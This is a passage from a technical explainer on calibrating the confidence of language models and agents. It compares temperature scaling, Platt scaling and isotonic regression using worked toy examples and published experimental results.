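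Lowering the sampling temperature can sometimes make text more varied. Mattei and Loureiro construct a model that writes two tokens, the first chosen from two almost equally likely options. After the slightly likelier option, the second token is also a nearly even choice between two, while after the other option it is nearly certain. When the temperature falls from 0.33 to 0.10, the model picks the likelier first token 60% of the time instead of 53%, so the second token is uncertain more often and the text becomes slightly more varied.

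### Rescaling one success confidence

An agent that reports a single confidence p has no list of class logits to divide. But p can be treated as the probability of "success" in a problem with two classes, where "failure" has probability 1 − p. Mattei and Loureiro show that raising probabilities to the power 1/T and normalizing them gives the same result as dividing the logits by T. For two classes, this is

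p_T = p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)) = σ(logit(p)/T),

where logit(p) is the log-odds of p and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts log-odds back to a probability. A confidence of 0.95 has log-odds of 2.94. At T = 4 this becomes 0.74, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.68.

**The ranking stays the same.** Dividing all the log-odds by the same positive number keeps their order, so AUROC is unchanged at every finite T. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) proves the stronger result that any threshold on the old confidences has a matching threshold on the new ones that accepts exactly the same answers. Scaling therefore cannot improve the trade-off between how many answers a user accepts and how many of them are wrong. Rounding can create ties, however. At T = 100, confidences of 0.55 and 0.85 become 0.5005 and 0.5043,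 which both print as 50%.

**Temperature scaling leaves a confidence of 0.5 unchanged**, because its log-odds are 0 and 0 divided by T is still 0. Dividing by T doesn't change the sign of the log-odds, so no confidence crosses 0.5. A T above 1 raises confidences below 0.5. Correcting an agent that is overconfident on most tasks will therefore also raise the few low confidences it gave, including any that were already right.

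**Confidences of exactly 0 or 1 do not move either**, because their log-odds are infinite. A single failure at a stated confidence of 100% also makes the log loss infinite, so an evaluator has to replace 1 with a slightly smaller number before fitting T. The scaled confidence depends on that number. At T = 4, 0.99 becomes 0.76, while 0.999 becomes 0.85.

Together with the lower bound on ECE, the fixed point at 0.5 limits what scaling can achieve. Suppose every confidence starts above 0.5 and the base rate a is below 0.5. After scaling with any finite T, the mean confidence is still above 0.5, so the lower bound gives

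ECE ≥ mean confidence − a > 0.5 − a.

If a = 0.22, for example, ECE stays above 0.28. Shen proves this result, and the proof does not depend on how the evaluator chooses T, so fitting T by minimizing ECE directly wouldn't help.

Shen also tested the limit on eleven small open models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, that stated a confidence with each answer to a multiple-choice question. In 8 of the 22 combinations of model and question set, the fitted temperature reached 100, the highest value the search allowed. Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters answered 25.5% of one set correctly. Its ECE fell from 0.687 before scaling to 0.262 after, just above the limit of 0.245. Shen reports that all eight combinations were within one percentage point of the limit, but the published accuracies imply differences of 1.5 to 3 points for three of them. These larger differences do not contradict the proof,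 because at T = 100 a confidence that began very close to 1 can still be a few points above 0.5.

The limit doesn't apply when the base rate is above 0.5. Qwen2.5-3B answered 75% of the same questions correctly, and temperature scaling lowered its ECE from 0.229 to 0.014.

### Why classifiers usually escape the limit

This explanation combines the formulas for the two cases and is a derivation, not an experimental finding.

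Guo and colleagues note that the top probability of a classifier with K classes approaches 1/K as T grows. It approaches 1 as T falls toward 0. The mean confidence changes smoothly between these extremes, so for any accuracy above 1/K, some T makes the two equal. With 100 classes the lower limit is 0.01, so temperature scaling can reduce an overconfident classifier's mean confidence to match an accuracy of 70%. Matching the averages does not guarantee that every bin lies on the diagonal, but it removes the lower bound that a gap between them places on ECE.

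Guessing at random among K classes of equal size gives an accuracy of 1/K. A classifier reaches the limit only if it does no better than chance, and few people would want to calibrate one like that.

For an agent's success confidence, K is 2 and the limit is 0.5. If the agent gives every task a confidence above 0.5, it is in effect a classifier that always predicts "success". With a base rate of 0.42, that classifier is right 42% of the time, which is worse than a coin flip. But an agent that solves 42% of hard programming tasks may be very capable, since random guessing would solve practically none. The limit comes from reducing a large space of possible patches to "success" and "failure", and it affects even capable agents when their tasks are hard enough.

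### The 100-task example at different temperatures

The invented agent with 100 tasks meets both conditions. Its confidences range from 0.55 to 0.95, and it succeeded on 42 tasks. The table shows its results at several temperatures. ECE is calculated with one group for each original confidence.

| T | Mean confidence | ECE | Log loss | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no scaling) | 0.81 | 0.39 | 1.16 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
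| 2 | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Limit as T grows | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Scaling with T = 4 cuts ECE by more than half, but the agent is still overconfident by 18 percentage points, and its Brier score is still worse than the 0.244 of a constant forecast at the base rate. Reporting only ECE would make the scaling look like a success.

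Log loss keeps falling as T grows, so no finite temperature is best. To see why, write zᵢ for the log-odds of the confidence on task i, and yᵢ for the success label. The slope of the total log loss with respect to 1/T, at the point where 1/T = 0, is

Σ (½ − yᵢ) zᵢ = ½ (sum of zᵢ over failures − sum of zᵢ over successes).

In the example, the log-odds total 93.7 for the failures and 76.8 for the successes, so the slope is positive. Because the loss is convex in 1/T, it then rises with 1/T everywhere, and so falls as T increases. An evaluator can compare the two totals before fitting a temperature. If the failures have the larger total, the software will return the highest temperature it allows.

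As T increases, confidence approaches 0.5 on every task. At that limit, the agent loses what little ranking ability it had, and the ECE is still 0.08, the distance from 0.5 to the base rate of 0.42. If T could be negative, the best fit would have 1/T ≈ −0.09, which would give the agent's most confident attempts the lowest confidence, even though its confidence tended at least weakly to rise with success.

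If the agent's true success rates were the ones observed, another sample of 100 tasks would give a finite temperature about one time in five. When it did, the fitted T would nearly always be above 9, where ECE is still about 0.12.

Temperature scaling can work very well on an agent whose confidences are on the correct side of 0.5. The second invented agent gave 0.51 to each of its 50 successes and 0.49 to each of its 50 failures. At T = 0.01 these become 0.98 and 0.02, and ECE falls from 0.49 to 0.02. Here log loss keeps improving as T approaches 0. Mattei and Loureiro warn that the same thing happens when a labelled set is too small to contain an error, and scaling then makes the model more overconfident. They mention keeping T at 1 or above as one safeguard. Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis (2026) used this limit in *Releasing the Inner Jev* for language models that choose from a list of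 options, and still fitted temperatures of 6.0 and 7.2 for one overconfident model. The safeguard would leave the second invented agent uncorrected, so it suits models that the evaluator already expects to be overconfident.

### What an intercept repairs

Platt scaling adds a second fitted number. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) writes it on the log-odds of a confidence p as

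p_new = σ(a × logit(p) + b).

With a = 1 and b = 0, the confidence doesn't change. With b = 0 and any positive a, this is temperature scaling with T = 1/a. The intercept b adds the same amount to every log-odds, so a nonzero b changes a confidence of 0.5, which temperature scaling leaves unchanged.

Fitting the slope a and intercept b to the 100 tasks by minimizing log loss gives a = 0.25 and b = −0.75. This slope compresses the log-odds about as much as T = 4 does, so the intercept causes almost all of the difference between the last two columns of this table.

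| Stated confidence | Success rate | After T = 4 | After Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.49 |

The mean confidence is now 0.42, equal to the base rate. Fitting an intercept by log loss always makes these two averages match on the fitting data, because the loss reaches its minimum only when they do. ECE falls to 0.02, compared with 0.18 at T = 4 and 0.08 in the limit of high temperature. A user who accepts work only at a confidence above 0.5 would accept all 100 attempts after temperature scaling with T = 4 and none after Platt scaling.

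Platt scaling does not improve the agent's weak discrimination. Its slope is positive, so the ranking stays the same, and the new Brier score of 0.2405 is barely better than the constant forecast's.

The ECE of 0.02 is also too low, because it was measured on the same tasks used for the fit. On 100 new tasks, a perfectly calibrated agent with these confidences would have an ECE of about 0.09 by chance alone. The paper on gated automation avoids scoring a fit on its own data by dividing the answers into ten parts and correcting each part with a map fitted on the other nine. If an agent runs each task more than once, all runs of a task should go in the same part.

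Shen's experiment shows the effect of the intercept on real models. On questions outside the fitting set, the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 had an ECE of 0.687 before scaling, 0.262 after temperature scaling and 0.030 after Platt scaling. For Qwen2.5-3B, which had 75% accuracy, the two methods did almost equally well (0.015 and 0.014). Platt scaling could also help when accuracy was above one half. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters answered 75.8% of the questions correctly, and its ECE was 0.114 after temperature scaling and 0.027 after Platt scaling.

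Temperature scaling became the standard because its restriction is an advantage for classifiers. Mattei and Loureiro prove that it is the only correction linear in the logits that never changes the predicted class. An intercept for each class could turn a correct prediction into a wrong one, so the restriction protects a classifier's accuracy. It has no such benefit for an agent, because lowering a success confidence from 0.55 to 0.33 does not change the agent's patch.

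Some recent work chooses the calibration method by the type of outcome. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) uses temperature scaling for image classes and Platt scaling for language tasks with pass/fail outcomes. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) finds temperature scaling's restriction to one parameter typically unnecessary, since Platt scaling includes temperature scaling as a special case.

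### Corrections with more freedom, and how much data they need

Histogram binning replaces each confidence with the success rate of its bin in the fitting data. Isotonic regression, which can also draw reliability diagrams without fixed bins, replaces each confidence with the height of the fitted curve at that point. Neither method has to leave a confidence of 0.5 unchanged, and neither assumes that the errors follow a straight line on the log-odds scale.

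On the 100 tasks, isotonic regression brings ECE to exactly 0. But it replaces 0.55 with 0.30, a success rate measured on only ten tasks, so the new confidence could easily be wrong by ten points or more. Isotonic regression can also merge different confidences. In Shen's data, it reduced an average of 20 distinct values to about 5, and in the worst cases to one. A user then has fewer thresholds to choose from, and with only one value can't use confidence to separate good answers from bad ones.

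Temperature scaling gave Guo and colleagues' image classifier a lower ECE than three more flexible corrections did. It reduced ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, compared with 2.7% after histogram binning and 5.0% after isotonic regression. A correction with a full matrix of weights raised ECE to 25.5% because it had thousands of parameters to fit on 5,000 images.

Khan and Misri measured how many labelled items each method needed for each type of question. Temperature scaling came close to its lowest error with 10 items. Platt scaling needed about 20 to reach a comparably low error, histogram binning 40 and isotonic regression 80. With 320 items, Platt scaling had the lowest error. These results support using temperature scaling when labels are scarce, but Laya answered well over half of the questions correctly in the three types whose accuracy the paper lists. For an agent with accuracy below 50%,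 temperature scaling would be the wrong correction even if ten items were enough to estimate the temperature precisely, and using another ten runs to fit an intercept would be worthwhile.

The more flexible methods may differ little once there is enough data. In the code-revision study, replacing Platt scaling with histogram binning or isotonic regression changed ECE by only 0.01 to 0.02.

All these corrections assume that new tasks resemble the ones used for fitting. Khan and Misri refitted 33 versions of Laya with a temperature for each question type. This improved calibration for 31 versions when the test items came from the same mixture of datasets, but for only 21 when they came from a dataset left out of the fit. A change in difficulty could hurt an agent's calibration in the same way. If the invented agent moved to tasks with a base rate of 0.22 and stated the same confidences, Platt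 scaling would still give an average confidence of 0.42, and the agent would again be overconfident by 20 points.

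## Why calibrated tokens do not give calibrated answers

A language model's probabilities can match how often each next token occurs and still be a poor guide to whether its answer is correct. This gap is the usual reason for doubting that temperature scaling, which adjusts token logits, can calibrate open-ended output. The argument has four premises:

1. A token probability is a prediction of the next token.
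2. A correct answer has many possible wordings, which divide its probability between them.
3. The probability of any one wording falls as the text gets longer.
4. Correctness depends on what an answer means, whatever its wording.

Therefore, a temperature that makes token probabilities accurate does not necessarily make the confidence in an answer accurate, although it often does on short factual questions.

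### One answer in three wordings

*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) uses the question of whose servant Launcelot Gobbo is in a Shakespeare play. The answer is Shylock. Suppose a model starts its reply with "Jessica" 40% of the time, "Shylock" 35% and "It's" 25%, and "It's" always continues as "It's Shylock". After "Shylock", it stops 60% of the time and otherwise adds "in Merchant of Venice". These probabilities are invented.

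The probabilities of the complete replies are then 0.40 for "Jessica", 0.25 for "It's Shylock", 0.21 for "Shylock" and 0.14 for "Shylock in Merchant of Venice". The most probable text, "Jessica", is wrong. The most probable meaning is the correct answer, Shylock, because the three replies that give it have a combined probability of 0.60, which is the semantic confidence in Shylock. A confidence computed from the exact text "Shylock" would be 0.21, which is also a correct probability, but of that wording rather than of any reply with that meaning.

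Dividing the token logits by T (and treating each piece of text as one token) changes the probabilities of the two meanings as follows.

| T | Shylock, in any wording | Jessica |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.37 |

Temperature does not affect which class a classifier ranks first, but here the model's most probable answer changes from Shylock to Jessica at T = 0.25. Raising the temperature would lower a classifier's top probability, yet it raises the model's confidence in Shylock because the model has two ways to start that answer and only one way to start Jessica.

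### Answers of 20 and 200 tokens

If every token has a probability of 0.99, a 20-token answer has a probability of 0.82 and a 200-token answer has a probability of 0.13. If the model is right 70% of the time at both lengths, the short answer's probability is too high and the long answer's is far too low. With only one alternative token at each step, correcting the probability to 0.70 requires a temperature of 1.14 for the short answer and 0.73 for the long one, so no single temperature can correct both.

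Averaging the token probabilities removes this conflict, since both answers then have a confidence of 0.99, and a temperature of about 5.4 would lower both to 0.70. But if the tokens were already calibrated, so that those with a probability of 0.99 were the right next token 99% of the time, a temperature of 5.4 would undo that calibration. Fitting T to the tokens would give 1 instead. Calibrating the tokens and calibrating the answers would then require different temperatures.

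Averaging also discards the answer's length, which may be informative. A longer answer usually makes more claims, so it has more chances to contain a mistake.

In *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whole-text probability on real long answers. A long answer can be partly correct, so "80% confident" could mean either an 80% chance that the whole answer is right or certainty that 80% of it is. They therefore grade answers on a scale, typically from 0 to 5, and express confidence as a probability for each grade. Their calibration error averages the ECEs for each grade, weighted by how common the grade is.

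Whole-text probability typically put the confidence on the lowest grade, as the length argument suggests. On ASQA, a set of factual questions with long answers, its calibration error was 28%, the second lowest of six methods. But its correlation with answer quality was only 0.007, so it gave almost no information about which answers were good. The method with the lowest error, which compared each answer with other samples from the same model, had an error of 18% and a correlation of 0.47.

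### A stated confidence is generated text

When a model writes "90%", it samples the number from its token probabilities, like the rest of its answer. Scaling the logits before sampling changes how often it writes each number. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model would write 90% with probability 0.6, 80% with probability 0.3 and 50% with probability 0.1, for an average of 83%. At T = 2 the probabilities become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, and the average falls to 79%.

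If these are the only numbers the model writes, even a very high temperature cannot bring the average below 73%, which is the average when all three are equally likely. An agent that succeeds on 40% of its tasks would still be badly overconfident. If the agent always writes the most probable number, scaling has no effect, because 90% remains the most probable at every temperature.

An evaluator who wants to calibrate stated confidence therefore has to rescale the number after the model has written it, as in Shen's experiments. This rescaling is subject to the limit at 0.5. It treats the number as a forecast of success and doesn't depend on whether the model's tokens are calibrated.

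Huang and colleagues asked each of five models to grade its own answer several times, and used the distribution of grades as its confidence. Compared with repeatedly asking whether the answer was true, this lowered the average calibration error from 79% to 15% on news summaries, but raised it from 25% to 43% on questions that called for a list of answers. A higher sampling temperature directly affects this kind of confidence by spreading out the grades, but the model's underlying assessment may still be wrong.

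### Base models are often calibrated on meaning

Nakkiran and colleagues argue that base models, which haven't yet been tuned to follow instructions or please users, should often be calibrated on meaning even though they were trained only to predict tokens.

Suppose that on some group of questions, 70% of a base model's samples share the most common meaning, but that meaning is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability of every wording of the most common answer on those questions, so that their total falls from 0.70 to 0.60, would reduce the model's log loss by about 0.02 per answer. Training reduces log loss, so it should make a correction this simple, after which the model is calibrated on meaning.

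Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated on meaning exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They assume that training finds such adjustments, and support this assumption with proofs of weaker statements. The adjustment also has to begin with the first token, before any of the answer's wording is fixed. The model therefore needs to be able to estimate, from the question alone, how its answers would divide between meanings, but it doesn't need to identify the right one.

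They therefore expected two common practices to damage calibration. One is training a model on rewards or preferences, because the argument depends on log loss. The other is chain-of-thought, where the model writes out its reasoning before answering. On a hard maths problem, the model usually can't predict its answer until it has done the working.

They tested these predictions in more than 650 evaluations, on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Two of the four question sets were maths and two were factual. For each question they drew 50 samples at a temperature of 1 and grouped them by meaning. The results mostly agreed with the predictions:

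- **Base models without chain-of-thought** were nearly all well calibrated. The size of the model made little difference, and neither did asking for a full sentence instead of a word or phrase.
- **Instruction-tuned models** were often miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence.
- **Chain-of-thought** led to poor calibration on the maths problems, even in base models that were calibrated when they answered immediately.

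A comparison of three versions of Mistral 7B suggests that preference training causes the miscalibration. The base model and a version tuned on example replies, both trained with log loss, were fairly well calibrated. A third version was trained further with direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to favour the better of two replies, and it was significantly miscalibrated. This is only one family of models, but the result is what we would expect from the argument about log loss.

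With chain-of-thought, the base models were underconfident. On grade-school maths problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but many samples disagreed with it. If 30 of 50 samples give the right answer and the other 20 give various wrong answers, the confidence is only 0.60 even though the majority answer is correct. Instruction-tuned models using chain-of-thought were also underconfident on the grade-school problems but overconfident on competition-level ones. A temperature fitted on one of these sets would probably push confidence in the wrong direction on the other.

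Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed mechanism more directly, on Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained a small add-on to predict the distribution of the model's own answers from a maths question alone. The model tended to be well calibrated where these predictions were accurate. The test doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so a developer could use it to guess where calibration will fail before collecting any labels.

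These results weaken the inference from the first premise, because a model trained only to predict the next token can still become calibrated on the meaning of its answers. But most agents run on models trained with rewards or preferences, and they reason or call tools before they answer, so they usually lack both conditions that favour this calibration.

### Fitting one temperature and sampling again

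Tuning often leaves models overconfident, and a temperature above 1 might reduce that overconfidence. Lamb and colleagues tested this on three instruction-tuned models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Ministral 8B) using three sets of factual questions. TriviaQA and Natural Questions require the model to answer from memory, while SQuAD supplies a passage that contains the answer.

For each model and dataset, they fitted a single temperature on about 60,000 questions with reference answers. They then generated ten new answers to each of 2,000 test questions at that temperature. A smaller language model grouped the answers by meaning, and the confidence was the share of answers in the largest group. They fitted the temperature on labelled data, as for a classifier, but then sampled with it, so both the text and the answer can change.

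The errors in the table are ECEs with equal-count bins. The accuracies come from a separate run of each model without any correction.

| Model | Dataset | Accuracy | Fitted T | Error at T = 1 | Error at T = 0.5 | Error at fitted T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | TriviaQA | 72% | 1.26 | 0.184 | 0.070 | 0.049 |
| Qwen | TriviaQA | 53% | 1.80 | 0.308 | 0.165 | 0.080 |
| Ministral | TriviaQA | 65% | 1.18 | 0.175 | 0.062 | 0.064 |
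| Llama | Natural Questions | 43% | 2.00 | 0.356 | 0.158 | 0.057 |
| Qwen | Natural Questions | 33% | 2.41 | 0.487 | 0.319 | 0.155 |
| Ministral | Natural Questions | 33% | 1.70 | 0.300 | 0.087 | 0.055 |
| Llama | SQuAD | 96% | 1.38 | 0.047 | 0.042 | 0.049 |
| Qwen | SQuAD | 94% | 1.75 | 0.051 | 0.050 | 0.058 |
| Ministral | SQuAD | 94% | 1.09 | 0.060 | 0.081 | 0.104 |

On the two datasets without passages, the fitted temperature cut ECE by at least 60% from its value at T = 1 in every case. Using equal-width bins makes almost no difference, and Qwen's errors after fitting were still 0.080 and 0.155. Llama's Brier score on Natural Questions also improved, from 0.358 to 0.200. A constant forecast at its accuracy of 43% would score about 0.24, so its confidences were worse than an uninformative forecast before fitting and better than one afterward.

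On SQuAD, all three models were already well calibrated, and fitting a temperature made them worse, to varying degrees. Llama's Brier score rose from 0.051 to 0.067.

The Natural Questions results also show an advantage of resampling. Ministral answered only a third of those questions correctly. If all its confidences had been above 0.5, rescaling them with a temperature would have left an ECE of at least 0.17. After resampling, its ECE was 0.055. New samples can scatter over many answers, so the share in the largest group can fall well below one half.

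### Why resampling can change the ranking

Rescaling an existing success confidence leaves AUROC unchanged, but in this experiment AUROC often rose, for example from 0.53 at T = 1 to 0.73 at the fitted temperature for Qwen on SQuAD.

Ties probably explain much of this. With ten samples, confidence can take only ten values, and a model that gives high probability to almost all its answers will have a confidence of 1 on most questions. Suppose a model's most likely answer has probability 0.999 on one question and 0.96 on another, and each question has only one alternative answer. At T = 1, all ten samples agree on both questions about 66% of the time, so the confidences tie at 1. At T = 2, the probabilities become 0.97 and 0.83, and this tie occurs only 11% of the time, because the samples for the second question usually include some disagreement.

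The ranking of questions by confidence can also change because questions differ in how many wordings and wrong alternatives they have. In the Shylock example, raising the temperature increased confidence in the leading answer, but it would lower confidence on a question with one right wording and many plausible mistakes, so two such questions could change places in the ranking.

Resampling at a new temperature can therefore reveal information that was in the model's logits but not in its first ten answers. But it doesn't always improve the ranking. For Ministral on Natural Questions, AUROC was 0.722 at T = 1, 0.728 at the fitted temperature and 0.748 at T = 0.5.

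### How strong is this evidence?

Lamb and colleagues present the strongest case against the claim that temperature scaling barely helps open-ended output, but three features of their experiment limit what it shows.

On both datasets without passages, T = 0.5 gave much smaller errors than T = 1 for every model. This is surprising because sampling at a lower temperature normally makes answers agree more, which should increase an overconfident model's error. The fitted temperatures, which are all above 1, also gave much smaller errors than T = 1. It is hard to see why lowering and raising the temperature would both help this much, so the runs at T = 1 may have differed in some other way. The fitted temperatures still gave lower errors than T = 0.5 in five of the six cases and practically the same error in the sixth, but these gains are smaller than the gains over T = 1.

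Lamb and colleagues fitted temperatures with ordinary log loss and with selective smoothing, a variant that applies log loss where the model's top token is right and pushes the probabilities toward an even spread where it is wrong. They then kept the temperature that gave the best Brier score for semantic confidence on 2,000 validation questions. That score depends on whether whole answers are correct, so the experiment doesn't show how well a temperature chosen only by token loss would do.

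Finally, the answers were very short, as the prompts contained four or ten worked examples that encouraged the model to write only the final answer. If a reply is just "Shylock", its first token determines most of the meaning, so calibrating that token nearly calibrates the answer. Lamb and colleagues chose short answers because they are easy to mark as right or wrong, but this choice also makes the gap between calibrating tokens and calibrating meaning about as small as it can be.

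### One temperature or one for every token

In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) fitted a single temperature on Alpaca GPT-4, a general collection of instructions and replies, and then tested it on other tasks. These conditions were less favourable, and the gains were much smaller. For free-response answers, they computed confidence as the average token probability on text the unscaled model had already written, so scaling did not change the answers or their accuracy.

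They also proposed adaptive temperature scaling, which adds a small network that uses the model's internal state to choose a temperature for each token. The table gives their ECEs on TriviaQA and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Model | Dataset | Accuracy | No scaling | One temperature | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | TriviaQA | 59% | 0.221 | 0.187 | 0.069 |
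| Qwen 7B Chat | TriviaQA | 50% | 0.272 | 0.269 | 0.254 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | TriviaQA | 68% | 0.150 | 0.065 | 0.061 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | TruthfulQA | 32% | 0.507 | 0.492 | 0.197 |
| Qwen 7B Chat | TruthfulQA | 23% | 0.372 | 0.313 | 0.165 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | TruthfulQA | 37% | 0.484 | 0.443 | 0.192 |

Four of the six reductions from a single temperature are below 0.05, which is the strongest evidence in these studies for the claim that temperature scaling barely helps. The exception is the larger Llama on TriviaQA, where one temperature did almost as well as thousands of separate temperatures.

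Adaptive scaling lowered ECE in every row, but ECE alone overstates the improvement. For the larger Llama on TriviaQA, the Brier score was 0.200 both without scaling and with adaptive scaling, and 0.185 with a single temperature. An adaptive correction can change the order of the answers, and here it seems to have improved calibration but reduced discrimination somewhat. On TruthfulQA, the smaller Llama's Brier score after adaptive scaling was 0.264, still worse than the 0.218 it would get if its confidence always equaled its average accuracy.

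(A single temperature can also change the order slightly when the confidence is an average. Take two answers of two tokens each, with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.90 in the first and 0.999 and 0.78 in the second. The averages are 0.90 and 0.89. At T = 2, with one alternative per token, they become 0.75 and 0.81.)

Most tokens in ordinary text have little to do with whether an answer is right. Xie and colleagues argue that a single temperature therefore suits the filler words and leaves the important tokens overconfident. Lamb and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion, arguing that an adaptive method, which uses a network with millions of parameters, can lower its training loss by fitting the filler, whereas a single temperature is not flexible enough to do so. In their experiment the adaptive method did worse, with an error of 0.149 for Llama on Natural Questions, compared with 0.057 for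 a single temperature. It often reached a training loss near zero without calibrating semantic confidence well.

Both could be right about their own setting. In the general instruction data, a temperature has to fit long replies full of filler, while Lamb and colleagues' data consisted of short reference answers. But the type of confidence, the models and the match between fitting and test data also differed, and any of these could explain the disagreement. Fitting one temperature on each kind of data and testing both on the same samples would help separate the explanations.

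### Two results that seem to settle the question

Two earlier findings about temperature, one against scaling and one in favour, appear directly relevant to open-ended output. Neither came from a test of a fitted temperature on such output.

*A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports a negative result for temperature scaling. In-context learning means putting worked examples in the prompt instead of training the model on them. The researchers scaled the probabilities of the answer tokens in classification tasks, where the model chooses from a fixed list of labels, such as whether a film review is positive or negative. With one example in the prompt, Llama 2 7B had an ECE of 0.223 on the reviews before scaling. They tried fitting one temperature for all prompts, one for each number of examples, and one for each exact prompt. The last worked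 best but only lowered the ECE to 0.176.

A more flexible correction, which fits a curve and then averages its values within bins, reduced the ECE to 0.004 on the same prompts. The errors evidently followed a pattern that a curve could correct but temperature scaling's single constant could not. Wording and length played no part in this weakness, since each answer was a single label.

Huang and colleagues report that "scaling the temperature" improved the calibration of long answers. They raised the sampling temperature of Llama 2 13B from 0.2 to 1, without fitting it to labels, and generated new answers at each setting. All their calibration measures improved, while the quality of the answers first rose and then fell. They measured confidence by the agreement between samples, which a higher temperature usually lowers. The result is encouraging for semantic confidence on long answers, but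 it isn't evidence about whether dividing the logits of an answer the model has already given would improve calibration. A user would also have to weigh the better calibration against the eventual drop in answer quality as the temperature rises.

### Which premises survive for each kind of confidence

The argument largely holds for confidence computed from token probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities makes confidence depend on the answer's length and wording, and a single temperature can't remove either effect. Averaging them keeps confidence from collapsing as answers get longer, but the average isn't a probability of being correct. A temperature can still bring the average close to the accuracy on one dataset, as it did for the larger Llama on TriviaQA. To do this reliably, an evaluator should fit the temperature to the success labels of whole answers.

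**For semantic confidence, most of the argument fails.** Grouping samples by meaning adds up the probabilities of different wordings, so having many wordings or long ones need not make the confidence too low. Tokens and meaning are connected closely enough that base models are often calibrated without correction, and a single fitted temperature can remove much of tuned models' overconfidence on short questions. The premise that still holds is that correctness depends on whether the answer's meaning is true, which agreement between samples cannot guarantee at any temperature.

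The premises about wording and length don't apply to stated confidence, because the model has already reduced its judgment to one number. Calibrating the model's tokens doesn't ensure that this number is right, and temperature scaling only changes how likely the model is to write each number.

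## Temperature scaling tested on agents

In 2026, three research groups published corrections to agents' confidence in whole tasks. One fitted a temperature, one used a fixed temperature as a baseline, and one used Platt scaling. On one set of hard questions, the fitted temperature cut ECE by two thirds, but the corrected confidences still had a worse Brier score than a constant forecast of 0.5.

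### A fitted temperature on three sets of questions

The most direct test is in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, which Zhang and colleagues presented at ICML 2026. Their agents answered questions by writing and running short Python programs, which could call a web search. Confidence was the average token probability in the agent's last step. Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned the success labels.

Zhang and colleagues tested temperature scaling on 500 short factual questions from SimpleQA, 448 graduate-level science questions from GPQA, and 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which are hard even for experts. GPQA questions are normally multiple-choice, but the researchers removed the options so that the agent had to write its own answer. They used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts and holds back each part in turn, and chose T by minimizing log loss on validation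 data.

| Questions | ECE before and after scaling | Brier score before and after | AUROC before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.101, 0.071 | 0.186, 0.178 | 0.699, 0.698 |
| GPQA without options | 0.424, 0.139 | 0.413, 0.258 | 0.614, 0.610 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.686, 0.436 | 0.561, 0.278 | 0.604, 0.628 |

Averaging token probabilities over the whole trajectory gave almost the same ECEs, which fell from 0.110 to 0.077, from 0.414 to 0.136 and from 0.685 to 0.433.

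Scaling worked well on GPQA when judged by ECE alone. But on both of the harder sets, the scaled confidences had a Brier score worse than 0.25, which is what a user would get by ignoring them and always assuming a probability of 0.5.

### Estimating the success rates

The 0.5 limit could explain these results, but checking this requires the agents' success rates, which the paper's tables don't include. It is possible to estimate them from the published scores. If an agent gives every task nearly the same confidence c and its success rate is r, then

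ECE = |c − r| and Brier score = (c − r)² + r(1 − r),

so r(1 − r) is the Brier score minus the square of the ECE. For Humanity's Last Exam after scaling, this is 0.278 − 0.436² ≈ 0.088, which gives a success rate of about 0.10 and a confidence of about 0.53. For GPQA it is 0.258 − 0.139² ≈ 0.239, which gives a success rate of about 0.39 and, again, a confidence of about 0.53. (Each equation has a second solution with a success rate above 0.5, but the agents' average token probability before scaling would then have been only about 0.2, which is implausibly low.)

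The agent apparently succeeded about four times as often on GPQA as on Humanity's Last Exam, yet its confidence after scaling was 0.53 on both. This fits the limit that temperature scaling cannot move a confidence from above 0.5 to below it. If all the confidences started above 0.5, no temperature could bring ECE below 0.40 on Humanity's Last Exam or 0.11 on GPQA. The measured ECEs were each about 0.03 above these minimums.

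These estimates assume that the confidences are nearly constant. The GPQA estimate is less certain because r(1 − r) hardly changes when r is near one half, so the success rate could be 0.45 instead. Zhang and colleagues also trained a different correction on Humanity's Last Exam and applied it to the other sets, which allows a partial check. The same calculation on its scores gives success rates of 0.40 for GPQA and 0.80 for SimpleQA, compared with about 0.78 for SimpleQA from the scaled confidences.

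The judge's mistakes matter most on the hardest set. If it mislabelled 5% of both right and wrong answers, a measured success rate of 0.10 would mean a true rate of about 0.06. Nearly half of the recorded successes would then be wrong answers, and the agent's confidence would look less informative than it is.

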